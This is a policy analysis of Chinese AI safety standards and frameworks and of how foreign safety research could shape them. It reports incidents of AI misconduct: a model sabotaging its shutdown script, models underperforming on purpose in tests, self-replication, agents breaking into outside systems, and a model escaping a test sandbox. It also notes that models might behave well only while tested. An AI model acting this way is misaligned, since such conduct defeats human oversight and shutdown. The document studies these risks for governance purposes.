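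Chinese officials acknowledge part of the problem. After the release of version 3.0, Wang Zhiwei of a technical centre at the CAC, the internet regulator, said China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, according to CNR's *What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026). He said the strength of safety guardrails needed the same testing. The state institute CAICT had written in its *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (January 2026) that defences were still exploratory and that testing was becoming harder.

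The framework isn't binding either, but regulators can still use it. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told the state broadcaster CCTV that it is a ruler against which regulators can measure companies (Hangzhou.com.cn, 2026, *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!*). They can use it to check whether a company has an emergency plan or keeps logs, but not to measure how deceptive a model is until someone writes a test for that.

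### Red and yellow lines from Shanghai

Researchers outside the standards committee have gone further toward setting thresholds. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and have since issued a second version. The framework's red lines mark outcomes that a developer must not allow, and its yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards.

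The idea has a documented foreign source. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper by researchers at the laboratory, proposes that safety should advance as fast as capability, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. It says its yellow line is meant to complement and extend "responsible scaling policies", and cites Anthropic's. Under such a policy, a company tests a model for dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards as those abilities grow.

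The laboratory then tested models against its own red and yellow lines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and AI that conducts AI research without control. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

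These results are more useful than a general warning because other researchers can dispute the tests and where the lines were drawn. But the models of July 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the reassuring result on cyberattacks is little evidence about current models. The laboratory also both drew the lines and judged whether models had crossed them, much as chatbot companies set and grade their own tests.

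In November 2026 Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, formerly called Zhipu, adapted the framework for models that anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, keep the same red and yellow lines but set the margin of safety by asking four questions:

- Where will people use the model, and who can oversee it there?
- Who might misuse it?
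- Which of its abilities would help them?
- How well could society withstand the attack or accident?

A company that offers a model only through its own service can watch for suspicious requests and block the user. It can do neither once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Attackers can then remove the safeguards and share the altered model. Tse and colleagues therefore want extra precautions to begin at a lower level of dangerous ability for open models than for closed ones.

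They leave loss of control out of their list of risks for open models because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This omission is questionable because, as they also stress, nobody can withdraw a published model, which would matter a great deal if users found that it evaded human control.

### Company promises and a national association

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body linked to CAICT. They promised to assign staff to safety, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and disclose more about their systems. The text resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul seven months earlier by Zhipu and other companies from several countries. However, it has no promise as specific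 as the Seoul signatories' promise to define intolerable levels of severe risk and not to deploy a model that exceeded them.

Compliance is hard to check. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, compared how leading AI companies managed risk. Its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found no public safety framework at three of them, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI. A company may have internal rules that it doesn't publish, but outsiders can't hold it to those. Z.AI's work on the open-model framework a year later is a real change, but the framework is general guidance for developers and doesn't report whether Z.AI's own models are safe.

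The China AI Safety and Development Association was founded in early 2025 as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, that represents Chinese safety research abroad. It doesn't license models or write TC260's standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in 2025 that a new international organisation led by China would replace the Association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. TC260 names that organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, as a platform for international work in version 3.0 of its framework. The Association may still be a convenient way to find Chinese researchers, but an agreement with it would not bind the CAC.

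### Which influence is proven

The evidence of foreign influence is strongest for texts by laboratories and companies, and weakest for TC260's framework.

| Chinese text | Link to foreign or international work | What the link supports |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards AI-45° Law* | Cites Anthropic's policies and says it extends them | Direct borrowing |
| Open-model framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI | Cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and thanks foreign reviewers | Direct use |
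| CAICT's 2024 report on AI risk | Says it draws widely on international experience | General influence |
| TC260's version 3.0 | Describes incidents that match foreign test results, without naming a source | Probable use of foreign evidence |
| TC260's version 1.0 | Lists dangers that scientists had named at a dialogue in Beijing | Resemblance |

The incidents in version 3.0 are the best evidence that foreign findings reached TC260's drafters. Palisade Research, an American group, reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model had sabotaged a script for shutting it down. Apollo Research in Britain had earlier found models doing badly on purpose in tests. The example of models breaking into outside systems closely fits the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, two months before version 3.0 appeared. TC260 almost certainly knew of that attack, and probably of the two studies, but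 this doesn't show that it adopted anyone's proposed remedy.

The evidence of influence is weaker for version 1.0. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed red lines against AI that copies itself, seeks power, helps build weapons or carries out cyberattacks. All four dangers appear in version 1.0. The drafters may have read the scientists' statement, or both groups may have drawn on ideas that had circulated for years. The same caution applies to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has a section on assessing loss of control and came out two months before version 3.0.

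Commentary on version 2.0 suggests that international work had a general influence on Chinese guidance. Hong, an expert quoted by China Daily, said China was "further aligning with international norms" and responding to shared ideas such as trustworthy AI. CAICT likewise said in its December 2024 report that it had drawn on other economies' efforts and on industry practice. Neither Hong nor CAICT identified a foreign paper that changed a Chinese rule.

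People who worked on the International AI Safety Report are another possible route. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel for the 2024 interim edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it. Ng later commented on the draft open-model framework, as did Stephen Casper, an American researcher who had also helped write the interim report. The route from the international report to the Chinese text can be traced fully here, because Tse and colleagues cite a later edition of the report and thank Ng and Casper.

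The link to TC260 is Zhou Bowen, who co-wrote *Towards AI-45° Law* and chairs the committee's AI safety group. TC260 set up that group in March 2026, so Zhou's appointment can't explain the first two versions of the framework. It might have affected the third, but Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026) names a cyberspace research academy and the CAC's own technical centre as the drafters, not Zhou's laboratory.

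Chinese scientists helped produce this research, so "foreign influence" is also too simple a description of it. Yao, Zhang and Xue co-authored the 2024 warning. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves in tests. The Communist Party has its own reason to worry about loss of control because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's.

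### Are the warnings mostly words?

Sceptics argue that Chinese officials care mainly about political content, and that mentioning severe risks makes their documents look modern and responsible. Much of the record supports this view. Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. When TC260 began turning version 1.0 into standards, the standards on labelling AI-generated content were among the first to take effect. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that much of the academic debate on AI governance had little influence on policy.

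The framework also serves other purposes. In version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting innovation its first priority. As in 2024, it lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't inspect their safety rules. That criticism suits China, whose companies publish many open models, though TC260 also admits that users can strip the safeguards from open models.

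The sceptical argument is weaker if it claims that the severe-risk passages were only for foreign readers, because TC260 releases the framework at a domestic cybersecurity event every September and bases standards on it. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic, although TC260 also publishes an English translation.

Developers' publications are better evidence of how they test their models than official documents are. DeepSeek's 2025 article in *Nature* on its R1 model included safety tests, but these dealt mostly with harmful answers, discrimination and attempts to get around safeguards. Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluation shows that Chinese researchers do test for deception and self-replication. But the laboratory is a research institute, and testing by a few institutes can't show that most developers do the same. China has nearly 1,000 large language models,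 according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

A foreign tester found one of the most serious recent problems in a Chinese model. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. Moonshot may have seen similar behaviour in its own tests, but if companies don't have to report such results, the public and foreign governments depend on outside testers to discover such behaviour.

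The sceptics are least convincing about agents. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and say that users should keep the final decision. TC260's planned mandatory standard on agents would make some of this binding. Officials probably moved faster here because agents were already leaking data and damaging systems, so the danger was easy to see and fitted their existing cybersecurity work.

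Nothing comparable has happened for biological weapons or deception. *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026), a longer text of the CCTV interview published by Chinese Press, says that Version 3.0 sets red lines for downloading and using open models. These red lines prohibit conduct by users but don't limit models' capabilities. No Chinese rule requires developers to test for either danger before release, and no Chinese company appears to have publicly delayed a model because it crossed a yellow line.

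## Where foreign safety research can enter the standards process

A foreign researcher who wants a Chinese standard to include a test for deception or resistance to shutdown can't simply join the standards committee TC260 and propose one. China's equal-treatment rules apply to foreign-owned companies registered in China, and a university or charity abroad has no comparable rights. Its work can still reach the drafters through a company on the committee, an international standard, a Chinese co-author or a publication that the drafters find useful.

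### Seats for foreign-owned companies

In November 2017 the Chinese government told standards bodies to treat foreign-invested companies the same as domestic ones. The text, which Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department republished, covers joint ventures and wholly foreign-owned companies but excludes companies based abroad and their Chinese branches. The Foreign Investment Law then guaranteed equal participation. It took effect in January 2020 and governs foreign investors and their companies in China, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2019).

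TC260 applied a similar rule when it recruited members for WG9, its AI safety group, in March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* says that companies, universities and research institutes could apply only if they had legal-person status in China. According to SESEC, the group's members soon included the Chinese units of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most experience of testing frontier models, are unlikely to be members because they don't offer their models in China.

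A company can apply to join a committee when it forms or later. The existing members vote on a late applicant, and the Standardization Administration approves the new membership list. Committees may also admit observers, who can read internal documents and speak at meetings but can't vote, according to SESEC's translation of answers from the Chinese market regulator. Members and observers can both influence a proposal or early draft before the public sees it.

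Foreign companies rarely have enough committee votes to decide anything. They held 3,517 seats (6.0% of the total) at the end of 2023 and 3,333 (5.4%) in mid-2025, according to SESEC's *Participation Statistics of Foreign Invested Enterprises in China's National Standardization Committees*. The 2025 figures imply that the average committee has about 45 members, and that committees with any foreign companies have about four such members. These members can explain a problem to the rest of the committee, but they can't block a draft by themselves.

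A company can also sit on a committee without being in the smaller group that writes the text. All 22 organisations that TC260 named as drafters of its January 2026 practice guide on AI applications are Chinese.

Foreign companies could mostly just observe TC260's work until 2016, when it let Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM take an active part in drafting. American and European business groups have nonetheless complained for years that their members join too late or without a vote. When the 2017 guidance came out, USITO's *New Guidelines on Foreign Participation in Standards Work* described it as an attempt to address problems foreign-owned companies were facing. USITO, which represents American technology companies in China, had given officials its views during the drafting. It would have preferred rules that made no distinction between foreign and domestic companies.

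The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China later warned that the country's "state-centric approach" could make standards more political, the South China Morning Post reported. The Standardization Administration said in 2025 that some foreign companies had found the system more receptive. Both sides have an interest in their version, since business groups lobby for better access and a company that publicly criticises a Chinese regulator may suffer for it later. The seat numbers are more reliable than either account, and they show wide access but little voting power.

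The bigger difficulty for safety researchers is that a company will usually promote only research that suits its business. Microsoft, for example, might support a clear test that its products already pass, but it has much less reason to ask for a stricter test of its own agents.

### Comments on public drafts

Foreign-owned companies can comment at three points: before the government approves a project, when the draft comes out, and after the standard takes effect. They register under their real names on a government website. TC260 usually gives an email address for comments on its drafts, so an organisation abroad can also write in, though it has no right to an answer.

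Time is often the main obstacle. In March 2026 the industry ministry allowed seven days for comments on plans for five mandatory smart-home standards, while another set of mandatory projects got a month, according to SESEC (2026). TC260 has allowed as little as three days for comments on a practice guide. A researcher can't translate a draft, check it against experiments and get an employer's approval in a week. Preparing comments before the draft appears is more practical. TC260 recruited experts for its standard on grading AI application risks well before it released the draft described in China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), so outsiders knew the text was coming.

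The best-known case in which foreign objections succeeded involved a wireless security standard called WAPI. In 2003 China announced that wireless networking equipment sold there would have to use it. Foreign manufacturers would have had to get the encryption method from a small group of designated Chinese companies, some of them competitors. Intel said it would not meet the deadline. In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative wrote to the Chinese government, and the next month China agreed in trade talks to postpone the requirement indefinitely.

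The WAPI objections changed the standard's legal force but not its technical content. They succeeded because a large industry and the US government applied pressure together. No such coalition exists for a better test of AI deception, so WAPI is weak evidence of how a research group's comments would fare.

Smaller changes are harder to trace. Chinese drafting groups keep a table of the comments they receive and what they did with each one, and TC260 has published such tables with some drafts. These tables would be the best place to look for a foreign comment that changed an AI standard. There appears to be no public example of a clause that changed because of a foreign safety researcher's comment. Comments are still useful for correcting a specific mistake, such as a sample that is too small, but drafters have usually settled what the standard covers by the comment stage.

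### International standards

China can adopt an ISO or IEC standard unchanged, modify it, or write its own text that draws on it. Experts from any member country can help write the original through their national body, which for Americans is ANSI. Their contributions enter the Chinese process at the start, because the international text becomes the first draft.

China has already adopted an international AI standard unchanged. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, in December 2023, and China issued it as GB/T 45081-2024 within a year. The standard requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its work, but it sets no limit on how often a model may deceive its testers. International committees agree more easily on management procedures than on pass marks, so the standards that countries adopt most readily tend to be the least specific.

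Adoption also leaves room for national differences. China's general standard for product carbon footprints is a modified version of an ISO standard. SESEC found that Chinese and European methods for electric-car batteries share a core logic but still differ on how to count green power, battery lifetime and recycling.

China's planned mandatory standard on AI agents does not adopt an international standard. The Standardization Administration of China's project list has a column for the international standard each project adopts, and the entry for the agent standard is blank. The drafters will have to take their tests from other sources.

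The drafters of China's mandatory standard may draw on their own international work. In July 2026, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen et al., 2026) proposed 55 measures of agent security and methods for testing them. Han, Chen and their co-authors work for China Mobile, one of the standard's three lead drafters. They submitted the paper to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules. Anyone can join an IETF mailing list and comment, whatever their nationality or employer. A foreign researcher can therefore criticise a lead drafter's ideas publicly and in English while the Chinese standard is still unfinished.

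That opportunity is limited because an IETF draft is only a proposal, and this one expires on 6 January 2027 unless China Mobile renews it. Different people may also be working on the Chinese standard. But Xinhua reports that China Mobile built its approach to agent security on earlier work in several standards bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), so ideas do move between its international and domestic projects.

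There are plenty of meetings at which to raise such ideas:

- The chairs of two ISO/IEC subcommittees spoke at TC260's meeting in Kunming, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 2nd Standardization Week 2025 Held in Kunming*.
- CESI, which runs TC260's secretariat, hosted a forum in Shanghai in 2026 with delegates from the United States, Britain and other European countries, as SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* describes.
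- At the same Shanghai conference, Sebastian Hallensleben of Europe's AI standards committee said that European work was expanding toward measurable quality and testing methods, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026).
- An ITU workshop in September 2026 had a session on how to test the security of agents.

SESEC (2025) reports that SC42, China's national AI subcommittee, will also push for international adoption of Chinese benchmarks, including frameworks for evaluating artificial general intelligence. China needs other countries' votes for this, which gives foreign experts some bargaining power. They could offer to support a sound Chinese test in return for changes that make it stricter or easier to check.

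### Group standards

An industry association can issue a standard without going through the national approval process. The China Software Industry Association published *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) on 10 October 2025, and it took effect the same day. Each association chooses who helps write its standards. Some associations admit foreign-owned companies, and SESEC sometimes passes on calls for co-drafters to European companies.

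A group standard can supply a tested text for a later national or international standard. SESEC (2026) reports that in June 2026 the ITU approved work on a security standard for systems that connect vehicles with roads, drawing on a standard from the China Society of Automotive Engineers. But a Chinese association and Chinese sponsors took that text to the international level, and no foreign AI safety group is known to have done the same.

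The weakness of group standards is that anybody can ignore them. Chinese officials are trying to reduce duplication among local and association standards, and SESEC says they have eliminated nearly 2,000 "zombie standards" that nobody used. In 2026 they also sought comments on a revised national code for association standards. ANSI commented on a draft of the code, so comparing that draft with the final text could later show whether ANSI's comments had any effect.

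### Joint research and open publication

A researcher at CESI, CNCERT or Shanghai AI Laboratory can propose a method in a meeting that foreigners can't attend. A joint paper gives that researcher a method they understand and have a reason to defend. The paper helps most before a standards project starts and during the first draft. CCSA (2026), the Chinese communications standards association, reports that the market regulator has approved a national guide on turning research results into standards, including how to judge whether a result is ready. A Chinese partner could use the guide to justify the effort to an employer.

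Joint work has influenced frameworks by Chinese laboratories and companies, but no public record traces a TC260 requirement to a paper with foreign co-authors. Official approval is probably easier to get for broad subjects than for a joint study of how models evade control, which would be more sensitive for both governments. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), Wei Kai of CAICT and John Higgins, a British technology-industry figure, lead a programme on standards for responsible AI, and more than 30 experts attended a meeting in May 2026.

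Foreign researchers can publish openly without a partner or permission from China. Drafters can then use a published test when they propose, write or revise a standard. TC260 has used foreign findings about misbehaving models in this way, at least as examples of risk. SESEC also describes TC260's proposed standard on AI users' personal information as aligned with several foreign texts, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which anyone can download.

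Chinese drafters are not obliged to read foreign papers, however, and those who do may include a paper's warning but not its test. Researchers can make a test more likely to be adopted by making it easy to run in China. Many published tests use an American model to grade the answers, and Chinese testers may not have authorised access to it. A version with an openly published grading model, instructions in Chinese and results for several Chinese models would save a drafter weeks of work. Tests of dangerous abilities need more care, because publishing the tasks can teach the ability or make the test unreliable.

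### Legal limits in both countries

American export rules leave more room for standards work than many people assume. They generally don't control research that is already public. After the United States put Huawei on its Entity List of restricted organisations in 2019, some American companies avoided standards meetings that Huawei attended because they feared that technical discussions would count as illegal exports. The Commerce Department created an exemption in 2020, widened it in 2022 and completed the current rule in July 2024. The rule lets Americans share less sensitive technology and some encryption technology with listed organisations for standards work, if they intend the standard to be published.

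The exemption doesn't cover everything shared at a standards meeting. Advanced chip technology remains controlled, and sanctions law applies separately. An American who joined a drafting group with Huawei could explain a published shutdown test but would need legal advice before showing the group an unpublished tool for breaking into networks.

Funding is a tighter limit for many academics, because the National Science Foundation plans to ban work with blacklisted organisations starting in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Privately funded researchers don't face that ban. A Justice Department rule has also restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China since April 2025, so a test set built from thousands of real medical conversations might be illegal to share with a Chinese partner.

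On the Chinese side, four sets of rules matter most:

- Foreign NGOs. Under a 2017 law, a foreign nonprofit must register an office with the police and have an official Chinese sponsor, or work through a Chinese partner that files for a temporary activity of up to a year. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes come under separate rules, so a university is usually a simpler partner than a charity.
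- Data. Rules issued in March 2024 let data from academic cooperation leave China without a security assessment if it contains no personal information or "important data". The second term is still hard to apply. In spring 2026 SESEC was passing on a call for help with association standards on how to identify such data.
- Software flaws. A 2021 regulation forbids people in China to give details of an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A joint test of hacking agents could easily find such a flaw.
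- Secrets. The revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, also requires officials to protect "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets. The 2023 version of the anti-espionage law covers documents and data related to national security even if they are not secret.

The secrecy rules complicate standards work because a draft is most useful to a foreign expert before it becomes public. Even so, a foreign researcher should not ask a Chinese colleague for an unpublished draft. The colleague would bear most of the risk, and it is often hard to predict what officials will consider sensitive.

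An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. A Chinese institute can cite it to support a request for permission to study a test developed abroad.

### An illustration: from a shutdown test to a clause

This example illustrates how a test could move from foreign research into the standards process. Apart from the published research and the official project plan, the example is hypothetical.

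Palisade Research gave AI models a series of simple tasks, warned them that a script would soon shut down the computer, and checked whether they let the script run. In an early version, an OpenAI model sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs even though the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. The mandatory standard on agents is the natural place for such a test because its April 2026 draft already covered emergency shutdown. The drafters have 18 months under the official plan, so the standard is due around the end of 2027.

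1. The foreign team publishes its code and repeats the test on agents that people in China use. The work could fail here if the agents behave well only because the task is artificial.
2. Shanghai AI Laboratory repeats the experiment and reports the results in Chinese. It is a suitable partner because it has tested models for deception and self-replication, and its director chairs WG9. American researchers would have to check their funding terms and the restricted lists first.
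3. The laboratory takes the method to the drafting group. This is the likeliest entry point and also the likeliest place to fail, because China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT lead the drafting and could decide that the method is too new for a binding rule.
4. The group writes a clause and a test. A suitable clause might say that an agent must stop within a set time after an authorised command and must not alter, delay or disable the stopping mechanism.
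5. During the public comment period, the foreign team and any sympathetic member company check the numbers. Companies may argue for fewer runs or an easier pass mark.

A clause that required "testing" without setting a number of runs would let a company stop at ten. If an agent resists shutdown in 7% of runs, a tester who tries only ten times has a 48% chance of seeing no resistance. A tester who sees no resistance in 300 runs can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, at least under the conditions tested.

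The drafters might also keep the clause without achieving its purpose. An engineer could check that the stop button works on an idle agent and never test whether a busy agent interferes with it. Xinhua says the drafters want requirements that testers can check, which is encouraging, but it is easier to check that the button works than that an agent won't interfere with it. Even a good test could fail later if a model recognised it and behaved well only during testing.

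Partial success is more likely than the full sequence. CAICT might add the test to its voluntary benchmark, or TC260 might describe it in a practice guide. Either step would give Chinese testers experience with the method before the next revision of a national standard.

### Which routes are most realistic

For a foreign safety researcher in late 2026, the routes rank roughly as follows.

1. Open publication comes first because anyone can do it now, with few legal barriers, and foreign findings have already reached TC260's texts. It gives the researcher almost no control over what the drafters do with a test.
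2. International standards bodies come second. China's adoption of the AI management standard is the clearest case of a whole text crossing over, and the IETF draft offers direct contact with a lead drafter. The work is slow and the results are often general.
3. Joint research with a Chinese institute may be the best way to get a detailed test into a draft. American funding rules and suspicion in both capitals put it third for Americans. For researchers in Singapore or Britain it may deserve second place.
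4. Foreign-owned companies on TC260 can speak at the right moment, but they are few and have their own interests.
5. Public comments are cheap and worth sending when a draft contains a clear error. They come too late to change much else.
6. Group standards come last because a foreign researcher needs a willing association to write one, and companies may then ignore it.

The first and third routes work best together, since a Chinese partner can do far more with a test that is already public. This ranking of routes is based on a handful of cases and could change quickly. If TC260 published a table showing that it had accepted a foreign laboratory's comments on the agent standard, public comments would rank higher.

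### Better standards for censors and soldiers

Some critics would object that a foreigner who improves a Chinese standard may also improve censorship, and this objection is strong for chatbot standards. According to CSET's summary, the draft generative AI standard emphasizes preventing detrimental content, which in the final text includes calls to overthrow the state. A better method for making models refuse dangerous requests would probably also make them better at refusing political ones. Researchers can avoid this by not working on keyword lists, refusal tests and content filters in such standards. Tests of whether an agent obeys a stop command or lies about its actions are of very little use to a censor.

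The military objection applies to a different set of tests. An army would like an agent that stops reliably on command and might use it more widely as a result. But the army can read a published test whether or not TC260 adopts it, so the time to weigh that risk is before publication. Joint research also passes on tacit knowledge, which is a reason to limit hands-on work to tests of control and honesty and exclude tests that show how to draw out a model's hacking or weapons knowledge.

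Standards can also serve trade policy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists technical standards among the trade tools that China's government can use because it ties state and corporate interests together. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, describes how the state rewards companies for working on standards. A foreign safety expert could unknowingly help write a requirement that only Chinese products can easily meet. One check is whether a foreign company could run the required test with its own equipment and get the same result. WAPI would have failed that check, because foreign manufacturers could not obtain the encryption method on their own.
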